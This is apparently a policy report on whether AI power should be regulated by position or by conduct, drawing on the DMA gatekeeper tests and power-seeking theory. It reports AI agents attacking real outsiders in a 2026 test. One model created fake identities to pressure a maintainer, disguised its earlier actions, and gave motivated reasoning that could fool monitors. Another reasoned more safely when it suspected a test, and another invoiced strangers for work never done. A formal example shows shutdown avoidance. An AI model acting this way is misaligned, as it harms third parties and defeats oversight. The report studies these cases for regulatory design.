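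3. Until then, observed conduct is an unreliable guide, because a model can sometimes tell that someone is testing it.
4. Great influence can do severe harm with no misbehaviour at all.
5. A regulator can measure position before any harm occurs.
6. A regulator should therefore attach at least some duties to position alone.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 give separate reasons to distrust a good record, so the conclusion could still hold if one of them were false. Premise 5 is only roughly true, because the figures in existing laws measure position only indirectly.

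### Does harmful conduct appear in time?

Carlsmith compares power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or resist containment. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it. If it planned well and expected people to stop it, it would have a reason to behave until they no longer could, so its record would show no misconduct while they could still act on it.

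This requires a system that is patient and good at hiding. A clumsier one might misbehave early and on a small scale, as happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was measuring how well seven models could hack. In 122 runs, it asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous activity.

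In ten of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations outside the simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

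Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. That explains only part of the behaviour, because the model also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions.

The incident counts against a strong version of premise 2, since people discovered the misconduct while they could still stop it. But the agents had been active for up to three days before UK AISI noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The premise also claims only that harmful conduct *may* appear too late, and one conspicuous failure is poor evidence of how a more careful system would fail.

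### Testing a model that suspects a test

UK AISI says that testing a model's alignment, or what it will do when it has the opportunity, is a significantly harder scientific problem than testing its capabilities. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. This was reassuring about one kind of misconduct, but it couldn't rule out others, such as an attack on an outsider's software.

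After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model works on a hacking exercise and can attack someone uninvolved (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They ran each scenario several times, again with the filters off.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
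|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical difficulties, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

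The newer Anthropic models almost stopped attacking, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from the newer models being safer and how much from their being better at recognising the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

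Asking a model about its intentions does not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on to continue its task. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With enough of them in place, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every run. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

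Mythos 5 often justified its actions on the grounds that the maintainer was part of the simulation. As evidence, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also keep such files. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning". It could mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning by giving a harmful act an innocent explanation.

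Models can also have better grounds for such a belief. Anthropic investigated incidents in its own tests in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

Premise 3 is well supported, but it doesn't apply equally to good and bad test results. An attack during a test is strong evidence of a problem, even if the model's output describes the target as simulated, while a test without an attack is only weak evidence of safety. This is a good reason not to exempt a powerful system on the basis of a clean record, but a bad record should still be taken into account.

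### How influence can do harm without misbehaviour

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none plotted or seized anything.

In their account, people keep economies and governments roughly on their side explicitly, through votes, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy, and implicitly, because companies and governments need their work and cooperation. The implicit influence is easier to overlook. About 60 per cent of US output goes to pay for labour, and around 70 per cent of output is consumer spending, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people.

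AI could gradually weaken this dependence. A company that lets AI systems make its decisions may work faster and more cheaply than one that waits for human approval, so its competitors have to do the same. As AI replaces workers, less money goes to wages, and households have less to spend. Companies then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want, and strikes and boycotts become less effective.

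Governments could change in a similar way. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and fairly content. If it can live on taxes from AI companies, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and that check would disappear if machines did their work.

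These changes could reinforce one another, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying against limits on it. Some remedies would solve one problem but create another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, people could buy things again, but they would depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

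People might remain comfortable while their share of influence shrinks towards zero, or they might become unable to afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument depends on how completely AI replaces human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that AI eventually competes with people in nearly all cognitive tasks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI kept needing human partners, workers would keep some bargaining power. The comparison with oil states is also only suggestive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil.

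If the mechanism is right, however, a search for misconduct would find nothing, because every company and every AI system would be doing what its customers wanted. This supports premise 4, but it is a weaker reason to designate particular companies. Suppose that 200 AI suppliers each do half a per cent of a country's office work. Together they have replaced every office worker, but none is large enough to be a gatekeeper.

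Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide measurements, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These measures are also structural, but a high reading would be a reason to change policy rather than to designate gatekeepers.

### Power as the range of goals within reach

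A regulator that judges by position needs a definition of power that does not depend on anyone's aims. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power mathematically as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Their model has an agent that moves between a limited number of states. A reward function says how good each state is for the agent, and so represents its goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, says how much future rewards count compared with present ones. The power of a state *s* is then:

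POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the greatest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot change where it already is. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, so power does not grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

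Suppose an agent at Start can either let its operators switch it off or keep running. If it keeps running, it arrives at Job A, and from then on it can stay where it is or move between Job A and Job B. Once it is off, it stays off. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1.

- From Off, the agent receives the same reward for ever. The average of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so the power of Off is 0.5.
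- From Job A, the agent can choose whichever job has the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the power of Job A is about 0.67.

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. By this definition, the agent seeks more power by keeping running than by allowing the shutdown.

It is also the better choice for most goals. Take the rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and assign them to the three states in every possible order:

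| Off | Job A | Job B | Best choice for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Allow shutdown |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Allow shutdown |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Keep running |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Keep running |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Keep running |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Keep running |

Avoiding shutdown is best in four cases out of six, although none of the goals gives survival any special value. If there were nine jobs instead of two, and the agent could always move straight to any of them, the power of a job would be 0.9 and avoiding shutdown would be best in nine cases out of ten. The agent's patience also matters, because an agent that cared only about its next step would compare Off with Job A alone and choose each half the time.

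In this theory, an agent's power depends on its position, while power-seeking describes its choices. An agent at Job A has a power of 0.67 whether it resisted a shutdown to get there or its operators put it there. An agent whose goal matches one of the first two rows would switch itself off if it could, however much power it had. A structural test is meant to estimate the power of the position, and its result can at most be evidence that many possible goals would give the agent a reason to keep that power.

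The theorems cover agents that choose optimally in simple settings where they can see everything relevant, conditions that real AI models rarely meet. The follow-up *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The results also describe most possible goals, which differ from the goals developers give their systems. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so counting every arrangement of rewards equally may overstate the danger. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when one agent's power-seeking disempowers others.

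The measure also depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal were best served by being switched off, the Off state would have the most power. A regulator must also choose which goals to count. A hotel-booking site has many ways to rank hotels and hardly any to damage a power grid, so its power is large for one set of goals and negligible for another. A test for risk-relevant power should include only goals whose pursuit could do severe harm.

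### The case for judging by conduct

The main objection to structural tests is that a system's position doesn't reveal its aims. Two electricity companies might run their grids with AI systems of the same size and authority, one sound and the other with a flaw that makes it resist being taken offline. A structural test would give both systems the same result, although only the flawed one needs to be switched off.

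A test of position also covers harmless companies just because they are successful. About a third of the services that met the DMA's thresholds turned out not to be gateways. A size-based test for severe risk would misclassify many more, because most large companies have no obvious way to cause a catastrophe. These errors matter little if the only duty is a yearly emergency drill, but a ban on new products would be a heavy and unfair burden on a harmless company.

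A system with few users can also act dangerously. Mythos 5 is an example, and a test based on user numbers would not have singled it out. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, through a programme for defensive cybersecurity work. It almost certainly had far fewer users than the DMA's threshold of 45 million, and it may not have had the 10,000 registered business users in the EU that matter under the AI Act.

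Tests based on computing power or revenue would have done better. Anthropic's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold in California and New York, and a leading model of 2026 very probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But Opus 5.5 probably meets the same thresholds, and it did not try to deliver malicious code in any of the simulated runs. Structural tests would have justified examining both models, but they would not have indicated that one of them would attack strangers.

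In July, it would have been more useful to ask a different structural question, which is what this agent could reach. It had open internet access and no filters, and nobody was watching it in real time. These facts describe the agent's position but have nothing to do with market size. AISI has drawn much the same lesson and now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A regulator would find such permissions harder to count than users, because an operator can change them in a minute.

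### What designation contributes to Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith separates the question of whether AI systems will seek power in unintended ways from the question of whether this would grow until humanity had permanently lost power. Designation is relevant to the second question because it can identify systems with the money, access or dependent users that would let misaligned behaviour spread, but it cannot be used to predict whether any of them will misbehave.

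The July incident is evidence mainly about the first question. Mythos 5 acquired accounts and tried to access other people's computers, which nobody had intended. It did so to complete its task, which fits the idea that power is useful for many goals. The result fell far short of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

The incident stayed small partly because Mythos 5 had no right to approve code and had to persuade a maintainer, who refused. If the project had already given the model that right, the same behaviour could have put malicious software on the computer of everyone who installed the next version.

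Some invented numbers show why both questions matter:

| | Chance that it seeks power | Chance that this grows beyond recovery, if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, few users and little access | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| System B, runs essential services | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |

System B carries three times the overall risk of System A because of its position, even though System A is ten times as likely to misbehave. A regulator that looked only at conduct would therefore worry about System A. If better training cut System B's chance of seeking power to 0.2 per cent, its overall risk would fall to 0.06 per cent, below System A's, with no change in either system's position.

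The table also simplifies by treating position as fixed. A capable system might start with little access and acquire more, as Mythos 5 tried to do. A low score on a structural test is therefore reassuring only if the system could not improve its position before the regulator repeats the test.

### Structure to choose whom to examine, conduct to choose what to do

Under a middle position, a regulator uses structural evidence to decide which systems to examine and evidence of their conduct to decide what to do about them. A harmless company flagged by mistake then faces an examination rather than permanent restrictions.

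UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release shows what such an examination could look like. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI did not choose the model by a legal threshold, but a regulator could run the same tests on every model above one. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way, since models above the compute threshold must undergo evaluation and the Commission can restrict them.

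This division of labour fails where conduct is uninformative. A model that recognises it is being examined may pass and misbehave later, so regulators should keep monitoring models that pass. In gradual disempowerment, there would be no misconduct for an examiner to find. For that problem, Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that apply regardless of conduct, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy in particular fields. They expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them.

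A regulator that examines only models above a threshold would miss a small model that attacks people, so it also needs a way to respond to incident reports from anyone about systems of any size.

Waiting for a conduct finding also works only if the regulator can still act on it. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission could order Meta to restore access within days because the ban was public and easy to reverse. A hospital cannot safely switch off an AI system within days if nobody on its staff remembers how to work without it. The staff have to be ready before anything goes wrong, so the system's position must trigger the duty to prepare, without waiting for a conduct finding.

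The middle view is therefore more convincing if a system's position triggers some duties as well as an examination. Suppose an AI system runs a national power grid. Its position alone would require the operator to keep engineers who can run the grid by hand, have them practise doing so every year, and let outside testers examine the system. If the system attacked someone during a test, the regulator could order the operator to disconnect it, and the engineers could take over. The operator would have to keep the engineers even if the system passed every test.

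## The gatekeeper criteria tried on six kinds of AI power

The DMA tests for significant impact, an important gateway and a durable position, while risk-relevant power concerns severe harm that others could not readily stop or reverse. The two tests sometimes agree and sometimes differ sharply, as six cases illustrate:

- a leading cloud provider, such as AWS or Azure
- a mass-market assistant, such as ChatGPT, with well over 100 million users in the EU
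- a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that only its developer uses
- an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can download and run it, and which thousands of companies have copied
- an AI agent that runs a small online business at a profit, with annual sales of €2 million
- a companion chatbot, which people talk to for company, with 60 million users in the EU and a model far weaker than the leading ones

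The scores below are this report's own analysis and have no legal standing. They apply the DMA's three requirements even to cases outside its ten kinds of service.

| Case | Significant impact | Gateway | Durable position | Risk-relevant power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cloud provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Mass-market assistant | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | Moderate, higher if it can act for its users |
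| Internal frontier model | Only through its developer's size | No | No | Potentially high |
| Open-weight model | Spread over many companies | No | No single holder | Potentially high, but no single holder |
| AI agent's small firm | No | No | No | Low |
| Companion chatbot | Possibly | Weak | Possibly | Low with its present model |

The tests give the same result for the cloud provider. Hospitals and banks run their systems on its computers, and most could not switch to another provider within days if it failed or someone turned it against them. The Commission designated AWS and Azure because customers find it hard to switch, which is also partly why the providers are dangerous.

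For the assistant, the answer depends on what people let it do. If 20 million people only ask it questions, a faulty update gives them bad answers, and they can open a competitor's app in a minute. If the same 20 million let it send emails and make payments, that update could do damage in all their accounts before anyone noticed.

### Models that nobody outside can use

The internal frontier model is the clearest false negative. Its developer may be worth far more than €75 billion, but it cannot become a gatekeeper unless it provides a core platform service. Any duties it has for other services do not apply to the model.

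*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders cannot check that claim because the sources are anonymous. The models' capability is easier to confirm, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

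Employees at AI companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Mills describes a possible arrangement in which outsiders could use the models only through products for particular fields, such as science or business. A company's strongest system might then have a few hundred customers while a weaker one had hundreds of millions, so a user count would rank the weaker system higher.

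A model used only inside the company can still cause harm. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned model with that access could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors.

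An internal model should arguably score lower. Its developer can switch it off without disrupting hospitals or any other customers, so in that respect it is easier to stop than a popular product. But the engineers have to notice the problem first, and switching the model off does not repair a successor it has already helped to train.

Regulators also find internal models hard to see, because these models don't attract the user complaints, tests by researchers and scrutiny from competitors that released products do. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need to know a model's computing power and capabilities to establish that a law applies, but often cannot demand this information until they have shown that the law applies. New York's RAISE Act partly solves the problem by making large developers register and renew every two years, but the register does not list their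 internal systems.

California and New York both require large developers to assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers most internal models used for real work, which is a plausible but untested reading. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and a recital counts a model built into such a system as being on the market.

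### Copies that nobody controls

With the open-weight model, there is no obvious company to designate. Suppose that 3,000 companies each run a copy for 20,000 people in the EU. Together they have 60 million users, but each company is far below the 45 million threshold. The developer may have no customers. Once others have downloaded the model, the developer cannot switch off their copies or force them to install a correction.

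When 3,000 companies each run their own copy of a model, nobody can turn all the copies against their users with a single command. But every copy may have the same flaw, which each company would have to fix separately. Anyone who wants to use the model for an attack can also remove its safeguards and run it privately.

A developer that publishes its model may still keep control of it. Much of Android is open source, yet Alphabet is a gatekeeper for it. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (Yasar, Chong and colleagues, 2023) points out that open-source versions of AI systems often come with conditions that let the developer make money, and compares this with the Commission's case about Google's Android licences. Designating an AI developer could still make sense if it published its model but kept control of the updates and the store for add-ons.

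If the developer really has given up control of the model, designating the developer after release achieves little. Only a duty to test the model before publication would affect every copy. After publication, a regulator would have to deal with the companies that run the copies or the cloud providers that host them.

The working definition of risk-relevant power does not fit this case well either. It depends on who controls resources, decisions or dependent users, but here the danger comes partly from nobody having control. A test built on that definition would need a separate rule for releases that nobody can take back.

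### Rapid growth from a very small base

The AI agent's firm scores low on every criterion, which is probably right at its present size. Fully autonomous businesses are not yet very good at making money. In December 2026 the research company Andon Labs published the results of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five real businesses. The 15 businesses made 12 sales between them, and all lost money, for a total loss of $2,742.

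Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help. Many sound human businesses would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so the result is weak evidence of what the models could earn in a year. Models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending-machine business with an average of $15,515.

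A more promising real example is Skyfall AI, a start-up whose network of AI agents runs three small digital businesses that the company bought. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 per cent, revenue at another was 3 per cent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. These revenue figures do not show that the businesses are profitable. A human owner also approves the most important decisions.

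Small firms can still behave badly. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked its messages, one model, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The lab voided the invoices, and none of the models earned anything. Qwen 3.8 had very little power, since an email provider could stop much of its misconduct.

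Growth could change the firm's score. If the €2 million firm doubled its sales every six months, it would reach an annual turnover of €7.5 billion in about six years, and the DMA's turnover test requires three years at that level. The firm might meet the market-value test sooner. But the agent could acquire dangerous access long before the firm met either test, for example by winning a contract to manage a port's cargo systems.

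*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the law and economics think tank ICLE, argues that AI markets are more open than the DMA's model of digital markets assumes. A person gains little directly when more people use the same AI model, so network effects are weaker than on a social network. The paper adds that OpenAI and Anthropic would have been much less likely to succeed if established companies could easily extend their dominance into AI. It therefore warns against regulating before the market's structure has settled.

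That is a reasonable argument for patience about competition, although ChatGPT's earlier growth could also be a sign of a new position forming. It is a poor argument for patience about severe risk, because a company could do severe harm even in a highly contestable market. If a different company had the strongest assistant every year, each could do such harm while it led. A test for AI power should depend on whether a position could last long enough to do damage, which may take only a few days.

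### Popularity without capability

The companion chatbot would probably fall outside the DMA as well, though a test that counted only users would clearly cover it. It answers people but does not give them access to other services, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a virtual assistant, and few businesses reach customers through it.

For severe risk, that would mostly be a false positive. The chatbot may badly harm some users, for instance by encouraging a lonely teenager to avoid other people, and this is a good reason for consumer and child protection rules. But it cannot break into a power grid, and if its operator closed it down, hospitals and banks would carry on as before, though many people would be upset.

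There are two reasons not to ignore it. Even with a weak model, its operator could use the trust of 60 million people to influence an election. The operator could also replace the weak model with a much stronger one in a single update, while users kept talking to what seemed like the same character. A low score should therefore expire when the model or its permissions change.

### Could an AI system be an undertaking?

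A gatekeeper under the DMA must be an "undertaking", which the regulation defines as any entity that carries on an economic activity, "regardless of its legal status" and however it is financed. The definition includes all the companies in a group under common control. EU competition law also defines undertakings by what they do rather than by their legal form.

The definition of an undertaking is broader than that of a user, who must be a natural or legal person. Read literally, the DMA means an AI agent cannot be a user but might be an undertaking, if it counts as an "entity" that sells things. The legislators almost certainly did not intend this. The broad definition stops companies from escaping the rules through an unusual legal structure, and covers public bodies that trade.

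A court could more easily find that the agent belongs to somebody else's undertaking. In a 1999 case about Belgian dockworkers, the Court of Justice held that employees are not undertakings because they form part of their employer's. An AI agent that sells things for its owner is in a similar position. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where it gave an agent called Mona a budget and full operational authority. But Andon Labs signed the lease, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports, so the company would be the natural undertaking there.

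Legal scholars have mostly approached this question through cartels, where companies' pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without any agreement between people. *Algorithmic Collusion*, an article on the EU's ban on cartels (Article 101 TFEU), describes algorithms that make autonomous decisions to increase the profits of the company using them. Brambilla (2026), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, would hold the developers and users of such algorithms accountable through strict product liability, joint liability or vicarious liability (responsibility for what others do on one's behalf). In both accounts, people and companies remain legally responsible even when an algorithm can make its own decisions.

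Enforcement is another reason to keep it there. The Commission has to address a fine to a person or company that can pay it, and under current EU law an AI system cannot own money or appear in court. If the law let AI systems become undertakings, owners might try to leave the duties and debts with an agent that had no assets.

The criteria are harder to apply if an AI system controls companies without owning them. Ten companies might have different owners who all approve whatever the same agent recommends. The DMA defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence, which the agent may well have in practice. But the companies form a group only if one enterprise or undertaking controls the others. Unless the agent or its supplier counts as an undertaking with that control, the Commission would have to assess the companies separately and could not add up their turnover.

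The supplier is the best candidate for designation. If it can change how the agent makes decisions in all ten companies, it may have decisive influence over them, though it would surely argue that it only sells software. If nobody can change the agent any more, the Commission could still designate each company that met the requirements, but no one could make the agent comply. A test for AI power should therefore designate a person or company as responsible and separately identify the AI system that the duties concern.

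### What a test for AI power could keep and what it would replace

Much of the DMA's procedure would carry over to a test for entrenched AI power, including the presumption of gatekeeper status, the chance to rebut it, and the power to designate a company by judgement when a measure does not fit, as with cloud services.

The contents of the rebuttal would have to change. A company accused of having risk-relevant power should have to demonstrate, preferably in a practical exercise, that others can stop its system and recover from what it does. Proving that it has strong competitors or a good safety record should not be enough. Some basic duties should apply in the meantime, as they do under the AI Act, because a system can do harm before its status is settled.

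Regular review is also worth keeping, but it should happen more often than under the DMA. Article 4 requires the Commission to review existing gatekeepers at least every three years and look for new ones at least every year. The Commission can also reopen a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or the information was wrong. For AI systems, a review should start automatically when the facts change, for instance when an operator installs a new model or lets the system make payments. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark results for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. That schedule would suit AI systems better than the DMA's.

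A test for entrenched AI power would have to drop the list of ten services, because the list excludes internal models and anything else that doesn't connect businesses with end users. It would also have to drop the three-year wait. User numbers could remain as supporting evidence, but the main figures should measure what a system can do and how well people could manage without it.

### Four candidate indicators

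**Authority delegated to the system** means what the system may do without a person's approval. A regulator could record how much money the system can spend, which other systems it can change and how long it works unsupervised. For internal models, Charnock and colleagues would ask whether they usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers should be able to answer these questions from their own logs.

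The obvious way to game this indicator is to add a person who approves everything. A reviewer who has to check 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to check complicated code well. The regulator could insert faulty changes and see how many the reviewer catches. Permissions can also change after the regulator has recorded them. At Skyfall, two agents kept passing a website update back and forth, and the system then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent could settle such disputes.

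**Computing power controlled** covers the chips a system can use while it works, whereas existing laws count the compute used for training. The number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. If one copy needs eight chips, a developer with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies. Charnock and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of a developer's internal AI computing that goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research. They average this share over the month before publication.

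A developer could lower that figure by postponing work until the month was over, so a regulator would do better to pick the month at random after it has ended. The regulator could check the reported figure against cloud bills and electricity use. Those records might also reveal computing power that a system had obtained without permission, which would not appear in the developer's own figures. Charnock and colleagues warn that publicly disclosing a shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research, and suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

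**Ease of replacement** is how quickly the people who depend on a system could move to another one. The best measure is a timed drill in which a hospital or bank transfers its work. Customers may not know how much of their software relies on one supplier until they try to leave, so a questionnaire would be cheaper but less reliable. A supplier could game the drill by paying for a backup that has little real capacity, or one that runs on the same model in the same data centre, so the regulator would have to trace what each alternative depends on.

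**Reversibility of reliance** covers whether people could work without any such system for a while and whether they could undo what it has done. Having a replacement may not ensure either. A bank might replace its payment agent within a day and still never recover the money that the old one sent to criminals. Regulators could test how long staff can carry on by hand and how much they can restore from backups. Some of these tests should be unannounced, because a company that knows the date can bring in retired experts for the day.

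None of these indicators is enough alone. A published open-weight model would do very badly on reversibility even if it were harmless, because nobody can recall the copies. A large weather-forecasting system may use enormous computing power and have no authority to do anything. A regulator could presume risk-relevant power when both the system has authority over something that could cause severe harm and people would need more than, say, two days to stop it and recover. The grid system from the previous section would meet that test if its engineers had forgotten how to run the grid by hand, but the companion chatbot would not.

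Two days is only an illustration, and each sector would need its own limit. An intensive care unit may need an answer within minutes, while a tax office could wait a month.

### Gaming a threshold, and what Article 13 prevents

Any of these limits would give companies a reason to stay just below it. Article 13 of the DMA addresses one form of this by banning companies from dividing a service to get around the numerical thresholds, whether through contracts, commercial arrangements or technical means. If the Commission suspects such a split, it can demand information and still designate the company as a gatekeeper.

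If a video platform with 60 million users split into two apps of 30 million just to avoid designation, Article 13 would apply. Whether it applied would be less clear if the apps really served different purposes, because the DMA's annex treats services with different purposes as distinct. The rule is also specifically about splitting services. Meta reduced Marketplace's business users by limiting how many items people could list, which is not obviously a split. A developer that keeps its strongest model internal has no service to split.

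An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover more kinds of splitting. An operator could avoid a limit of €100,000 per system by dividing one powerful agent into ten, each with permission to spend €90,000. The regulator should add the agents' permissions together if they work on the same task or the same company controls them. It should do the same for variants of one model, because an internal system can fork into many versions after a single assessment, as Kwon and Casper note.

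Companies could also split a large change into small ones over time. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer largely decides what is material. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March it may be substantially different, although no single adjustment seemed important. If ten updates each improved its score on some test by 4 per cent, the total improvement would be 48 per cent, but a rule triggered by jumps of 10 per cent would never apply. The regulator should compare the system with the version it last assessed, not with the previous day's.

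Article 13's ban on splitting depends on a company's purpose, which can be difficult to prove. A rule for AI could instead depend on whether a change reduced the system's power or only the number used to measure it. If an operator divides the spending limit among ten agents, its AI can still spend €900,000 in total. Requiring a competent person to approve every payment above €1,000 reduces what the AI can do alone, which is what the regulator wants even if the operator does it to escape designation.
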